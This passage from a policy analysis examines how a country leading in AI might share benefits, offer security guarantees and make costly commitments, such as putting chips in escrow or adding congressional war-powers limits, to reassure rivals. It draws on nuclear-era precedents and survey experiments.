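Shared benefits may be more useful for bringing third countries into an agreement than for satisfying the main rival. Dennis and colleagues describe a collective action problem, in which every country gains if all follow common safety rules but each is tempted to ignore them. A leader can counter that temptation by giving access to its models or a share of its profits only to countries that comply. A country that could never have built frontier AI loses little by promising not to, so a fairly small benefit may be enough to persuade it.

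Some recruits could also enforce the bargain. American restrictions on chip exports depend on help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could stop helping if the United States stopped sharing benefits with them. Most countries have no such leverage over the leader. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leader could let these countries become dependent on its models and then threaten to cut them off unless they adopted its policies. Paying countries for restraint might also encourage some to start AI programmes in order to be paid to stop.

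Dennis and colleagues list as aims both building a coalition to keep technology from competitors and reassuring those competitors that their basic interests are safe, but these aims conflict. China is unlikely to be reassured if it sees the United States using the same benefits to recruit countries against it. China has its own version of the policy, a Global AI Governance Initiative that promises infrastructure and AI services to poorer countries.

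### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the nuclear powers should give some of their uranium and other nuclear materials to an international agency, which would use them for medicine, farming and electricity. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower thought the plan could begin without the worldwide inspections that had caused so much trouble in 1946. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, but it did not become the large store of nuclear material he had described. Congress preferred to supply other countries directly, under American conditions.

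The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made peaceful nuclear assistance part of a bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that only barred the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected that they would be giving up a great deal for nothing. The final text therefore included Article IV, under which all parties undertake to help with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. In return, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify that they hadn't.

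Stafford and Trager see this as their pact in practice. In their account, the superpowers made concessions because some countries could have built a bomb within a decade, and most of the others were far enough behind to accept civilian technology instead. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango disagrees, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that gave up the bomb and that it also shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. But Swango supports them on the point that matters most here, reporting that the other governments had demanded something in return for joining.

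The evidence on the effects of civilian nuclear assistance is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite several statistical studies in which countries that received it were more likely to pursue the bomb, and in some cases to get it. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the NPT made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether the whole system has done more harm than good. The statistics cannot easily settle the debate, because governments already considering a bomb had more reason than others to ask for reactors.

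India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. After that, according to work by Rebecca Davis Gibbons that Stafford and Trager cite, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and this persuaded some to join. Assistance seems to have given countries more ability to build weapons and, once suppliers attached conditions, more reason not to. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, which suggests that the reasons for restraint have usually prevailed, though alliances and American protection also contributed.

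The treaty is better evidence about recruiting third countries than about calming a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union both already had the bomb and were on the same side of the bargain, and neither was asking the other to remain permanently behind.

Countries that accepted foreign technology still had to worry about being cut off. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, Germany stopped building Iran's Bushehr power reactor, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. This helped convince Iran that it couldn't rely on foreign suppliers. A country in that position has a reason to enrich its own uranium, and enrichment plants can also produce material for bombs.

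A nuclear fuel bank is meant to remove one reason for a country to enrich its own uranium. It holds uranium suitable for power stations but too dilute for weapons, and sells it to countries whose usual suppliers have cut them off for political reasons. Russia opened such a reserve in 2010. The IAEA approved one of its own the same year, and a storage site for it opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. Several developing countries feared that accepting the fuel would take away their right to enrichment technology or leave them dependent on a few suppliers.

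An international body could likewise hold a reserve of computing power and AI models, so that the leader couldn't cut off a country on its own. This would work less well than a uranium reserve, because uranium keeps for decades and a two-year-old model may be obsolete. The reserve would need regular new models from the leader, and the leader could stop sending them.

### Who gets chips and models

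Access to AI comes mainly through trade, and governments restrict the parts they consider strategic. The United States limits exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, with help from Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have extended the limits on chips to many more countries and put conditions on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. A government that had planned its data centres around the rule would have had to start again.

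Deliberate sharing has been small by comparison. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export credit agency provided nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. A separate American partnership pledged $100 million for access and training in developing countries. A ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that there were still no systematic arrangements for sharing AI's benefits at the end of that year.

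For the most capable models, Dennis and colleagues recommend structured access, in which customers use a model on the developer's computers and the developer limits what they can do with it. This reduces misuse but keeps every customer dependent on the developer. Models that anyone can download offer more independence. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, the best of these were nearly as capable as the most advanced models, so a rival already had free access to much of what a cautious leader might offer it.

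Advanced chips are therefore probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China, but they would also do the most to narrow the gap. Relaxing the controls might also be a weak gesture of goodwill, because China could see it as the return of something it had been free to buy until October 2022. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leader could restrict trade in a technology and then present lifting the restrictions as a benefit.

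## Offering security guarantees

A rival that receives money and chips can still fear that the leader will one day attack it or bring down its government. The leader can address that fear directly with a security guarantee, a promise about how it will or won't use its power. Governments have made many such promises, and some of the best known failed.

### Four promises and their loopholes

The simplest security guarantee is a promise not to attack. The United Nations Charter already requires every member to refrain from attacking others, so a new promise mostly adds detail. A promise to defend commits the guarantor to help if someone else attacks the recipient. NATO members, for example, agree to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, though each decides for itself what help to send.

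A government that promises not to use a capability first can still fight by other means. China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. A government can also promise not to try to overthrow another government. Patell and Guest study a slightly different promise, which protects the survival of a country. A country can survive the fall of its rulers, but the rulers decide whether to launch a preventive attack, and they probably care about both their country's survival and their own hold on power.

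The table drafts each promise in plain words for an AI leader. No government has proposed these texts.

| Promise | Draft wording | What it would have to cover | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | "We will not use force against your territory, or damage your essential systems by any other means." | Missile strikes, sabotage of data centres, assassination of researchers, cyberattacks on power, banking and military networks | An attack that nobody can trace |
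| To defend | "If someone attacks you with AI, we will help you stop the attack and repair the damage." | Attacks by other states, by criminals or by AI systems that nobody controls | Sending help too late |
| Not to use a capability first | "We will not be the first to use AI to disable nuclear forces." | Cyberattacks on command networks and early-warning systems, and hidden software that prepares for them | Describing the preparation as spying |
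| To respect a government's survival | "We will not try to overthrow your government or choose its successor." | Invasion, coups, secret funding of opponents, AI-run influence campaigns, economic pressure meant to bring the government down | Acting through companies, allies or private groups |

The United States could offer China three of these guarantees. A promise to defend China would make little sense, because China mainly wants protection from the United States itself. Such a promise would suit smaller countries better, although China might see an American promise to defend its neighbours as a further threat.

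Cyber operations are hard to write into any of the promises, because the same network access often allows both spying and sabotage. Both governments spy on each other's networks, so a promise to stop all intrusions would probably fail within days. They could more realistically agree to tolerate most spying but put a few systems off limits. Nuclear command networks should come first, since any intrusion there could look like preparation for a disarming strike.

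Washington could also promise not to interfere in China by means short of war, but the promise could cover only what the US government does, orders or pays for itself. It has no legal power to silence the American newspapers, churches and exile groups that criticize the Chinese government. The promise would have to include work that contractors and AI companies do for the government, because otherwise the government could hire someone else to run an influence campaign. Beijing might still suspect that the US government was behind private criticism.

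### Ukraine's six points

The nuclear powers have long promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of them make an exception for a country that attacks them in alliance with a nuclear-armed country. Nobody enforces the promise. The nuclear powers have kept it, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against countries the promise doesn't cover, so it may have had little effect.

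Ukraine received a version of this promise after the Soviet Union's breakup left what the National Security Archive (2019) calls the world's third-largest nuclear force on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine asked for something like an alliance in return for giving up the weapons, but according to Euromaidan Press (2014), none of the countries it asked would agree. Instead, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine on 5 December 1994.

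The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) contains six short points. The three powers reaffirmed that they would:

1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
3. refrain from economic coercion meant to make it serve their own interests;
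4. seek immediate action by the Security Council to help Ukraine if it faced aggression with nuclear weapons;
5. not use nuclear weapons against it, with the usual exception.

In the sixth point of the Budapest Memorandum, all four countries agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments. Most of the commitments had no other means of enforcement. The promise to seek help from the Security Council applied only to nuclear aggression, and Russia could veto anything the Council proposed. The Ukrainian and Russian titles used "guarantees" where the English one used "assurances", as NV's *How Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons* points out, but the six points were the same.

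In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution that winter had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later claimed that the memorandum had obliged Russia only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The memorandum's first two points contradict him. In 2022 Russia invaded the whole country. Britain and the United States sent weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia but did not fight, which they had never promised to do.

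The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* argues that the signatories never regarded the memorandum as binding and that it created no mechanism to trigger help. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations as a treaty in October 2014, after losing Crimea. A firmer legal status would probably have changed little, because Russia also broke the UN Charter, which is binding.

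Besides security assurances, Ukraine received fuel for nuclear power stations, forgiveness of oil and gas debts and international standing in exchange for its deteriorating warheads, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024). Once Ukraine had burned the fuel, Russia could not take it back, whereas it could stop respecting the border at any time.

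### Libya and Iran

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports that before dismantling the nuclear programme, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. These assurances were not in a treaty, and Libya's only means of enforcing them was to keep the weapons programmes it was about to give up.

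In 2011 Gaddafi used his army against an uprising. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed his forces until the rebels won and killed him. Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" reneged. A defender of the intervention could reply that nobody had promised to help Gaddafi or stay silent if he attacked his own people. North Korea's government took a harsher view, describing Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country safe to invade.

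An AI leader that promised to respect a rival government's survival would have to decide whether the promise would still hold if that government massacred its own people. If the promise lapsed, the rival could fear that the leader would use any unrest as an excuse to abandon it. If it held, the leader would be promising not to intervene, and its own public might not tolerate that.

The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 had much stronger enforcement, though mostly on one side. Iran accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment and extensive inspections. In return, the United States, the European Union and the Security Council lifted sanctions, and the United States agreed not to reimpose the ones it had lifted as long as Iran complied. The agreement included no promise not to attack Iran or try to change its government.

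If one of the other parties believed that Iran was seriously violating the terms, it could take its complaint through a dispute procedure and then to the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. This arrangement, known as "snapback", kept the veto from protecting violators, which Baruch had fought for in 1946.

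Iran had no comparable protection. If the United States reimposed sanctions, Iran could stop honoring its own commitments, but it couldn't penalize Washington. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. By November the United States had restored its sanctions, which also deterred many European companies from doing business with Iran, even though their governments wanted to keep the deal. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits in stages, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, fairly close to weapons grade.

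In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most of the Security Council held that it had given up that right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The UN sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China rejected the move. The mechanism had worked as designed, but against Iran, which had suffered the first breach. To protect Iran equally well, the agreement would have had to give it something valuable as soon as American sanctions returned.

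### A pledge that held

To help end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy publicly pledged that the United States would not invade Cuba. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, calls this an important part of the settlement with the Soviet Union. Kennedy had tied the pledge to inspections in Cuba, which Fidel Castro refused, so the United States had an excuse to drop the pledge. But the Nixon administration reaffirmed the understanding in 1970, and the United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War.

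Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba covered little else. The United States kept up its trade embargo, and the Central Intelligence Agency went on supporting sabotage and plots to kill Castro. An AI leader's promise with the same gap would leave a rival exposed to the cheap, deniable attacks that AI may make easier. Kennedy also had a strong reason to keep his pledge, because an invasion would have risked war with the Soviet Union with or without an agreement.

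These cases cannot show how often guarantees work, because broken promises get more attention than kept ones, which may look unnecessary afterwards. Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* notes that Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same assurances as Ukraine. Russia has invaded neither, so the promise not to use force has held for two of the three countries that received it in 1994. But both stayed much closer to Moscow than Ukraine did, which gave Russia less reason to break its word, so the promise may have held only where it wasn't needed.

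The cases also differ from an AI offer in what the weaker side gave up. Ukraine and Libya surrendered weapons or weapons programmes and then had to rely on goodwill. China would keep its nuclear forces, so at first it could punish a breach itself, much as the Soviet Union could in 1962. If AI made those forces useless, China would be closer to Ukraine's position, but without having agreed to disarm.

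### Why strength makes promises weaker

A state that uses threats to get its way must convince its target that it will punish refusal and that it won't punish compliance. Making the threat more credible makes the assurance less credible, a problem Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion*. He reports that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that their targets often refuse because they expect punishment either way.

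The tension arises because a concession leaves the stronger state with less to gain from war, which makes its threat to fight less believable. Suppose a weaker state holds a prize worth 10, and the stronger state would lose 4 by fighting a war, whether or not it won. The stronger state's threat to take the prize by force is believable if its chance of winning is above 40%, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the weaker state hands over half the prize to keep the peace, fighting for the other half is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 80%, because 0.8 × 5 = 4.

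A state with a 60% chance of winning can therefore make both a credible threat and a credible promise to stop at half. At 90%, its threat is stronger, but its promise is not credible because it could expect to gain 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5 by fighting for the rest. AI might also reduce the leader's losses from war. If they fell from 4 to 1, fighting for the rest would be worthwhile at any chance of winning above 20%.

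Cebul and colleagues give two examples of this from American history. When American forces crossed into North Korea in 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was coming whatever Washington promised. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States refused to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his weapons, so he had little reason to cooperate. An AI leader would find it easier to deter an attack by threatening retaliation, but harder to convince its rival that it would be safe if it held back.

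### Two experiments on belief

Cebul and colleagues think a strong state can make up for this with a reputation for restraint, one of several costly signals open to an AI leader. They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising the president in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to act if refused, but said it looked forward to peaceful relations once the dispute was over.

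The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had the stronger forces in the area. They also randomly varied whether respondents read that China had kept a five-year-old agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or had pressed Vietnam to change the terms. The table gives the effects before adjusting for respondents' age, politics and other characteristics.

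| What respondents judged | Effect if China was stronger | Effect if China had kept its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Would China carry out its threat if refused? (5-point scale) | 0.40 more likely | No clear effect |
| Would China leave American forces alone if it got the islands? (5-point scale) | 0.18 less likely | 0.34 more likely |
| Should the United States resist the demand? (4-point scale) | 0.18 less willing | 0.29 less willing |

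A record of restraint made China's assurance more believable without weakening its threat. As the theory predicts, greater power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so overall people were readier to give in to a stronger China. The evidence for the effect on the assurance is also weaker. When Cebul and colleagues apply a strict correction for running several tests in their appendix, that effect narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance unless they also adjust for respondents' characteristics.

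Even a good record produced little trust. It raised the average answer about the assurance from roughly 1.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant China was as likely as not to make more trouble. Every group also heard something about Vietnam, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping the agreement earned trust or pressing Vietnam reduced it.

Takei points out another difficulty with this experiment: the version of China that broke its word had also behaved more aggressively. He therefore kept the behaviour the same in his own experiment, which he ran in May 2024 with 1,515 American adults. Everyone read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Half of each group also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All participants then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the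 country's future commitments.

Learning about the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan, an American ally, saw its rating fall by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the drop of five percentage points in the share likely to believe it was not statistically significant. Takei also asked about support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China did no worse than Japan on them. People who no longer believed a country's promises were often still willing to work with it.

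The gap between China and Japan makes it harder for an AI leader to make its promises credible by staking its reputation on them. If allies excuse each other's breaches, an American government that broke a promise to China might lose little standing in Europe or Japan, where it probably values its reputation most. China would be much less forgiving, but by then its opinion might no longer matter to Washington.

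### From survey respondents to leaders

Neither experiment surveyed foreign policymakers. As a rough stand-in for officials, Cebul and colleagues separately analyzed 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. A record of restraint had a somewhat larger effect on belief in China's assurance in this group than in the full sample, and it reduced willingness to resist about 1.5 times as much. But the group is small, and most college graduates over 40 have no experience making foreign policy.

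There is some direct evidence on whether elites react like the public. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons in which researchers had given the same experimental treatment to ordinary people and to politicians, officials or military officers. The two groups differed clearly in only 19 of them. But in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found that most of the treatments hadn't clearly affected either group, so the groups could easily look similar. After they removed unsuitable comparisons and pooled similar ones, only 28 treatments had a clear effect on the public, and elites reacted differently to 12 of those.

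Leaders probably react to power and past behaviour in the same direction as the public, since both help in predicting what another state will do, but the size of the effects is much less certain. Both experiments also asked Americans about promises by China or Japan, whereas an AI leader's offer would have to persuade Chinese officials to trust promises by the United States. Those officials would have secret intelligence and professional reasons for suspicion, and they would remember past American conduct, including the withdrawal from the Iran agreement. They would also bear the consequences if they guessed wrong.

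The power gap in the survey was modest too. Respondents were told that one side would win a fight in the waters near China. This reduced trust, but a record of restraint more than made up for the loss. A decisive strategic advantage would be a far larger gap, and no experiment has tested whether keeping one agreement, or even several, could offset it.

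## Making a promise costly to break

If past good behaviour cannot support a promise as large as an AI leader's, the leader can back its word by accepting a loss. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to do this. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if they later break a commitment, or they can sink costs by spending money upfront that they cannot recover. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes these methods by when the sender bears the loss and whether its later conduct affects the size of that loss. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal.

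| Signal | When the sender pays | Everyday example | Example for an AI leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A restaurant offers refunds to unhappy diners | A public pledge that would disgrace the government if it attacked |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The restaurant throws a lavish opening party | Spending billions on research into AI that respects other countries' sovereignty |
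| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | The restaurant signs a ten-year lease that it cannot cancel | An irrevocable commitment to fund an international monitoring centre |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | The restaurant leaves a deposit with a wedding party until it has served the meal | Placing AI chips under another country's control |

Many real signals combine several of these. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for a base in Europe.

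In December 2017 Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost the country nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Compared with a free signal, reducible costs raised the average rating from 3.11 to 4.04 at the low cost and to 4.95 at the high one. The other signals made no clear difference at the low cost. At the high cost, sunk costs raised the rating from 3.42 to 4.27 and tying hands raised it from 4.45 to 4.91, while instalment costs had no clear effect. Reducible costs had the largest effect partly because they started from the lowest rating, and at the high cost people found them about as convincing as tying hands.

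### Why an aggressive leader would pay too

Quek's respondents judged threats, and sunk costs work less well for promises of restraint. Patell and Guest show why with a game between a leader and its rival:

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but the rival knows only the odds.
2. The leader sends a signal and chooses how much to spend on it.
3. The rival sees the signal and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits.
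4. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and either exploits it or leaves the rival alone.

Peace is worth 0 to both sides. As in the earlier illustrations, suppose that each side loses 2 in a war and the rival loses 10 if it is exploited. An aggressive leader gains 4 by exploiting its advantage, and a restrained one gains nothing. If the rival thinks the two types are equally likely, it expects to lose 5 by waiting, which is more than the 2 it would lose in a war, so it will attack unless the signal changes its mind.

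Now suppose the rival agrees to wait if the leader first pays a fixed sum, but will attack otherwise. A leader that refuses loses 2 in the war, whichever type it is.

| Sum paid in advance | Restrained leader's result if it pays | Aggressive leader's result if it pays | Who would rather pay than fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Both |
| 3 | −3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Only the aggressive leader |
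| 7 | −7 | 4 − 7 = −3 | Neither |

A restrained leader would pay up to 2, because peace only saves it the cost of a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 6, because peace also lets it gain 4 later. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so the rival can't tell from such a payment which kind of leader it faces. A payment of 3 should alarm the rival, because only an aggressive leader would make it.

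With threats, the incentives are usually reversed. A country that badly wants a piece of territory will spend more than a bluffing country would to make its opponent back down, so spending is evidence of resolve.

Like sunk costs, instalment costs fail because both types of leader owe the money whatever they do. The leader might also stop paying. Quek notes that such a signal may need a separate penalty for missed payments, but a dominant leader would be well placed to ignore one.

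The result depends on war being equally bad for both types of leader. Suppose a restrained leader would lose 8 from a war, perhaps because it also cares about the people it would kill, while an aggressive leader would lose only 2. The restrained leader would then give up 7 to avoid war and the aggressive one would not, so the sacrifice would distinguish them. But this exception becomes less reliable as AI raises the stakes. If the gain from exploitation rose from 4 to 40, the aggressive leader would give up as much as 42.

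### A penalty as large as the temptation

Suppose instead that the leader faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. With a penalty of 3, an aggressive leader would still gain 1 overall by exploiting its advantage. With a penalty of 4, it would gain nothing, so Patell and Guest assume that it keeps its word. Both types of leader make the same promise, and the rival never learns which type it faces. It can still wait, because both will behave the same way.

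The threshold was also 4 in the example with a yearly prize, but it rose to 40 if AI made the prize ten times as valuable. A penalty set at 40% of the prize, instead of a fixed 4, would grow along with the gain, but the leader would have to agree in advance to risk an enormous sum.

In this simple game, a penalty of 3 is no better than none. That seems too strict, because a real rival wouldn't know exactly how much an aggressive leader stood to gain. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that the leader is aggressive, and thinks that an aggressive leader would gain 2, 4, 6 or 8, each equally likely. A penalty of 4 would deter an aggressive leader in half of these cases and cut the risk of exploitation to 25%. A penalty of 6 would cut it to 12.5%, below the 20% at which the rival is willing to wait. This is a good argument for Patell and Guest's advice to combine several measures, since penalties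 that are each too small may add up to a large enough one.

A large penalty can also reveal an aggressive leader, but only in a special case. Suppose an aggressive leader expects to lose 3 if it leaves its advantage unused, because the rival will catch up and threaten it. With a penalty of 7, it would lose 3 whether it kept the promise or broke it, so it would rather refuse the penalty and lose 2 in a war. A restrained leader would accept the penalty. The rival would then know which type of leader it faced, but if the leader were aggressive, the result would be the war the promise was supposed to prevent.

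### Chips as hostages

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) describes how Greek city-states sometimes exchanged hostages during the Peloponnesian War when oaths were not enough to support a peace agreement. A side that broke the agreement could expect the other to kill the hostages it had given. Patell and Guest suggest a less violent version, in which the leader places assets in escrow with a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. Because the leader no longer controls the assets, the penalty doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments being angry about the breach.

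Money is a poor asset to put in escrow because the leader will want it back. If the leader owes the rival 0.4 a year forever and recovers its deposit after ten years, it can stop paying the next day and gain 4. The rival would foresee this. Patell and Guest instead propose an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely while the leader goes on using it. Their best candidate is computing power. The leader would put a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run its models. If the leader broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

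Patell and Guest also consider returning the assets a set number of years after the leader reaches some level of AI capability. The rival would have that time to catch up or negotiate a more lasting settlement. This could work well for a promise to make payments over a limited period. If the leader owed only five yearly payments of 0.4, it would gain about 1.6 by defaulting at the start and 0.4 by skipping the last payment, so the holder could return the deposit in stages. But breaking a promise not to subjugate the rival could be as profitable in the fifth year as in the first, so the full deposit would have to stay in place for as long as the leader could subjugate the rival.

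Chips also lose value as better ones appear. If the leader deposited chips worth 8 and they lost a third of their value every year, they would be worth only about 2.4 after three years, so the leader would have to keep replacing them. But better AI models make each chip more useful, so the value of the deposit may rise along with the temptation to break the promise, which isn't true of money. Patell and Guest also suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or including famous historical artefacts, which AI cannot make more plentiful. However, even an artefact like the original Declaration of Independence seems unlikely to deter a government on the verge of world domination.

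Choosing the holder is harder than choosing the asset. A rival holding the chips could invent a breach and keep them. A close ally of the leader might look for reasons not to punish a breach. A neutral country seems better, but it would have to act against a leader that had just overpowered a major state. Destroying the chips at that point would gain it nothing and might bring retaliation, so its own promise to destroy them is hard to believe. Dividing the chips among several countries would help a little. If four countries each held chips worth 2, the leader would lose 4 even if only two of them destroyed theirs.

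The agreement would also have to define a breach. A missile attack is obvious, but a government can deny sabotage or a cyberattack. If the judges act on weak evidence, the leader may lose its chips unfairly. With a deposit of 4 and a 10% chance of a wrongful verdict in a given year, its expected loss that year would be 0.4, as much as it gives the rival. If the judges wait for certainty, a leader with a decisive advantage may win before they rule. A real agreement should also return the deposit if the rival attacks first. In Patell and Guest's model, the leader loses it in that case too, which would let the rival use an attack to inflict an extra loss.

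A dominant leader might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. This would be harder, but the leader might still succeed. If it had a 50% chance of saving its chips, they would have to be worth 8 to produce an expected loss of 4. With a 90% chance, they would have to be worth 40. If AI had also multiplied the gain by ten, they would have to be worth 400, four times the value of the whole prize. Escrow could therefore restrain a leader with a moderate advantage, but it would be nearly useless against one that could seize what it wanted from any country.

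Companies own most of the chips, so if the government broke the promise, their shareholders would suffer the loss unless the government had bought the chips or agreed to compensate them. An aggressive president might not care very much about a loss to shareholders.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. Reiter argues more broadly that governments prefer promises they can escape, because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. He is writing about promises to fight, and a promise not to attack carries less of that danger. But a government might still worry about losing its chips if it had to strike first in an emergency. It might also worry that once it had shown it could bind itself, rivals would demand promises about many other things.

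### Pledges made in public

A public pledge is much easier to arrange. The American government could declare that it will use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and stake its reputation on doing so. Private assurances are weaker, because a government gives up nothing by making them and can break them without anyone else knowing.

The penalty for breaking a public pledge comes partly from voters. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. The president might even become more popular. Other governments might be angrier, although the experiments on assurances suggest that friendly countries would forgive a lot. Those governments could refuse to trade or cooperate, but that matters only to an AI leader that expects to need them.

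The leader would probably still lose something by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest point out that a leader might prefer being rich and admired to ruling a frightened world. If it valued that preference at 1, this would cover a quarter of the penalty needed when the gain from a breach is 4, but only a fortieth when the gain is 40.

A pledge is also worth less if the government's recent conduct contradicts it. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that restraint is the best grand strategy for the United States in the age of AI, because its security is already good and AI's main effects will be economic. But it acknowledges that the United States carried out raids overseas and threatened to seize land in the first year of President Trump's second term. A Chinese official reading an American pledge to respect sovereignty would surely remember those actions.

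Regular diplomacy can help when the government changes, since a rival that keeps talking to American officials may notice if their aims are changing. The leader can also appoint people who have argued for restraint throughout their careers. Both measures require little of the leader, but neither is very reliable. A president can replace the officials, or they may change their minds as the country's power grows.

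### Laws on war and secret weapons

One advantage of domestic law over reputation as a restraint is that it doesn't depend on what foreigners think. If a president needed the consent of Congress to strike first, a rival would have to fear a strike only if both supported it. Suppose the rival sees a 40% chance that the president would want to exploit the country's AI lead, and a 50% chance that Congress would refuse. The risk then falls from 40% to 20%, just low enough for the rival to wait.

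In practice, presidents have found many ways around Congress. The Constitution requires its approval for war, but presidents have claimed their own authority to use limited force. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally end the fighting within 60 days unless Congress approves it. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the time limit did not apply. In 2018 the Trump administration concluded that its strikes on Syria were too limited to count as war under the Constitution. In 2025 the second Trump administration said it didn't need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, though some members of Congress disagreed.

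Patell and Guest propose a law that would at least require the president to consult Congress before using force against another country. Members of Congress introduced broader reforms in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none passed. The law would need a careful definition of force. The 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a first strike by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

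Covert action is a larger gap. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress about a covert operation before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances", the president may limit notice to eight senior members of Congress, and can renew this restriction after 180 days. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires an explanation "in a timely fashion" but sets no deadline. Patell and Guest conclude that Congress could remain uninformed indefinitely. They suggest setting a deadline, ending the renewals and informing more committees when an operation might amount to a use of force.

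Secrecy reduces the value of a congressional veto. In the example above, if secrecy let the president bypass Congress in half the cases where it would have refused, the risk would rise from 20% to 30%. The rival would then attack, even though the law had not changed.

The Pentagon also keeps its most sensitive weapons secret through special access programmes. For some of these, the defence secretary can restrict information to a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest banning this extra secrecy for weapons developed with AI and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only against an aggressor. They recognize that new rules could backfire by convincing rivals that the weapons were nearly ready. Rivals would also struggle to check whether the Pentagon was following the rules if it kept the programmes' existence secret.

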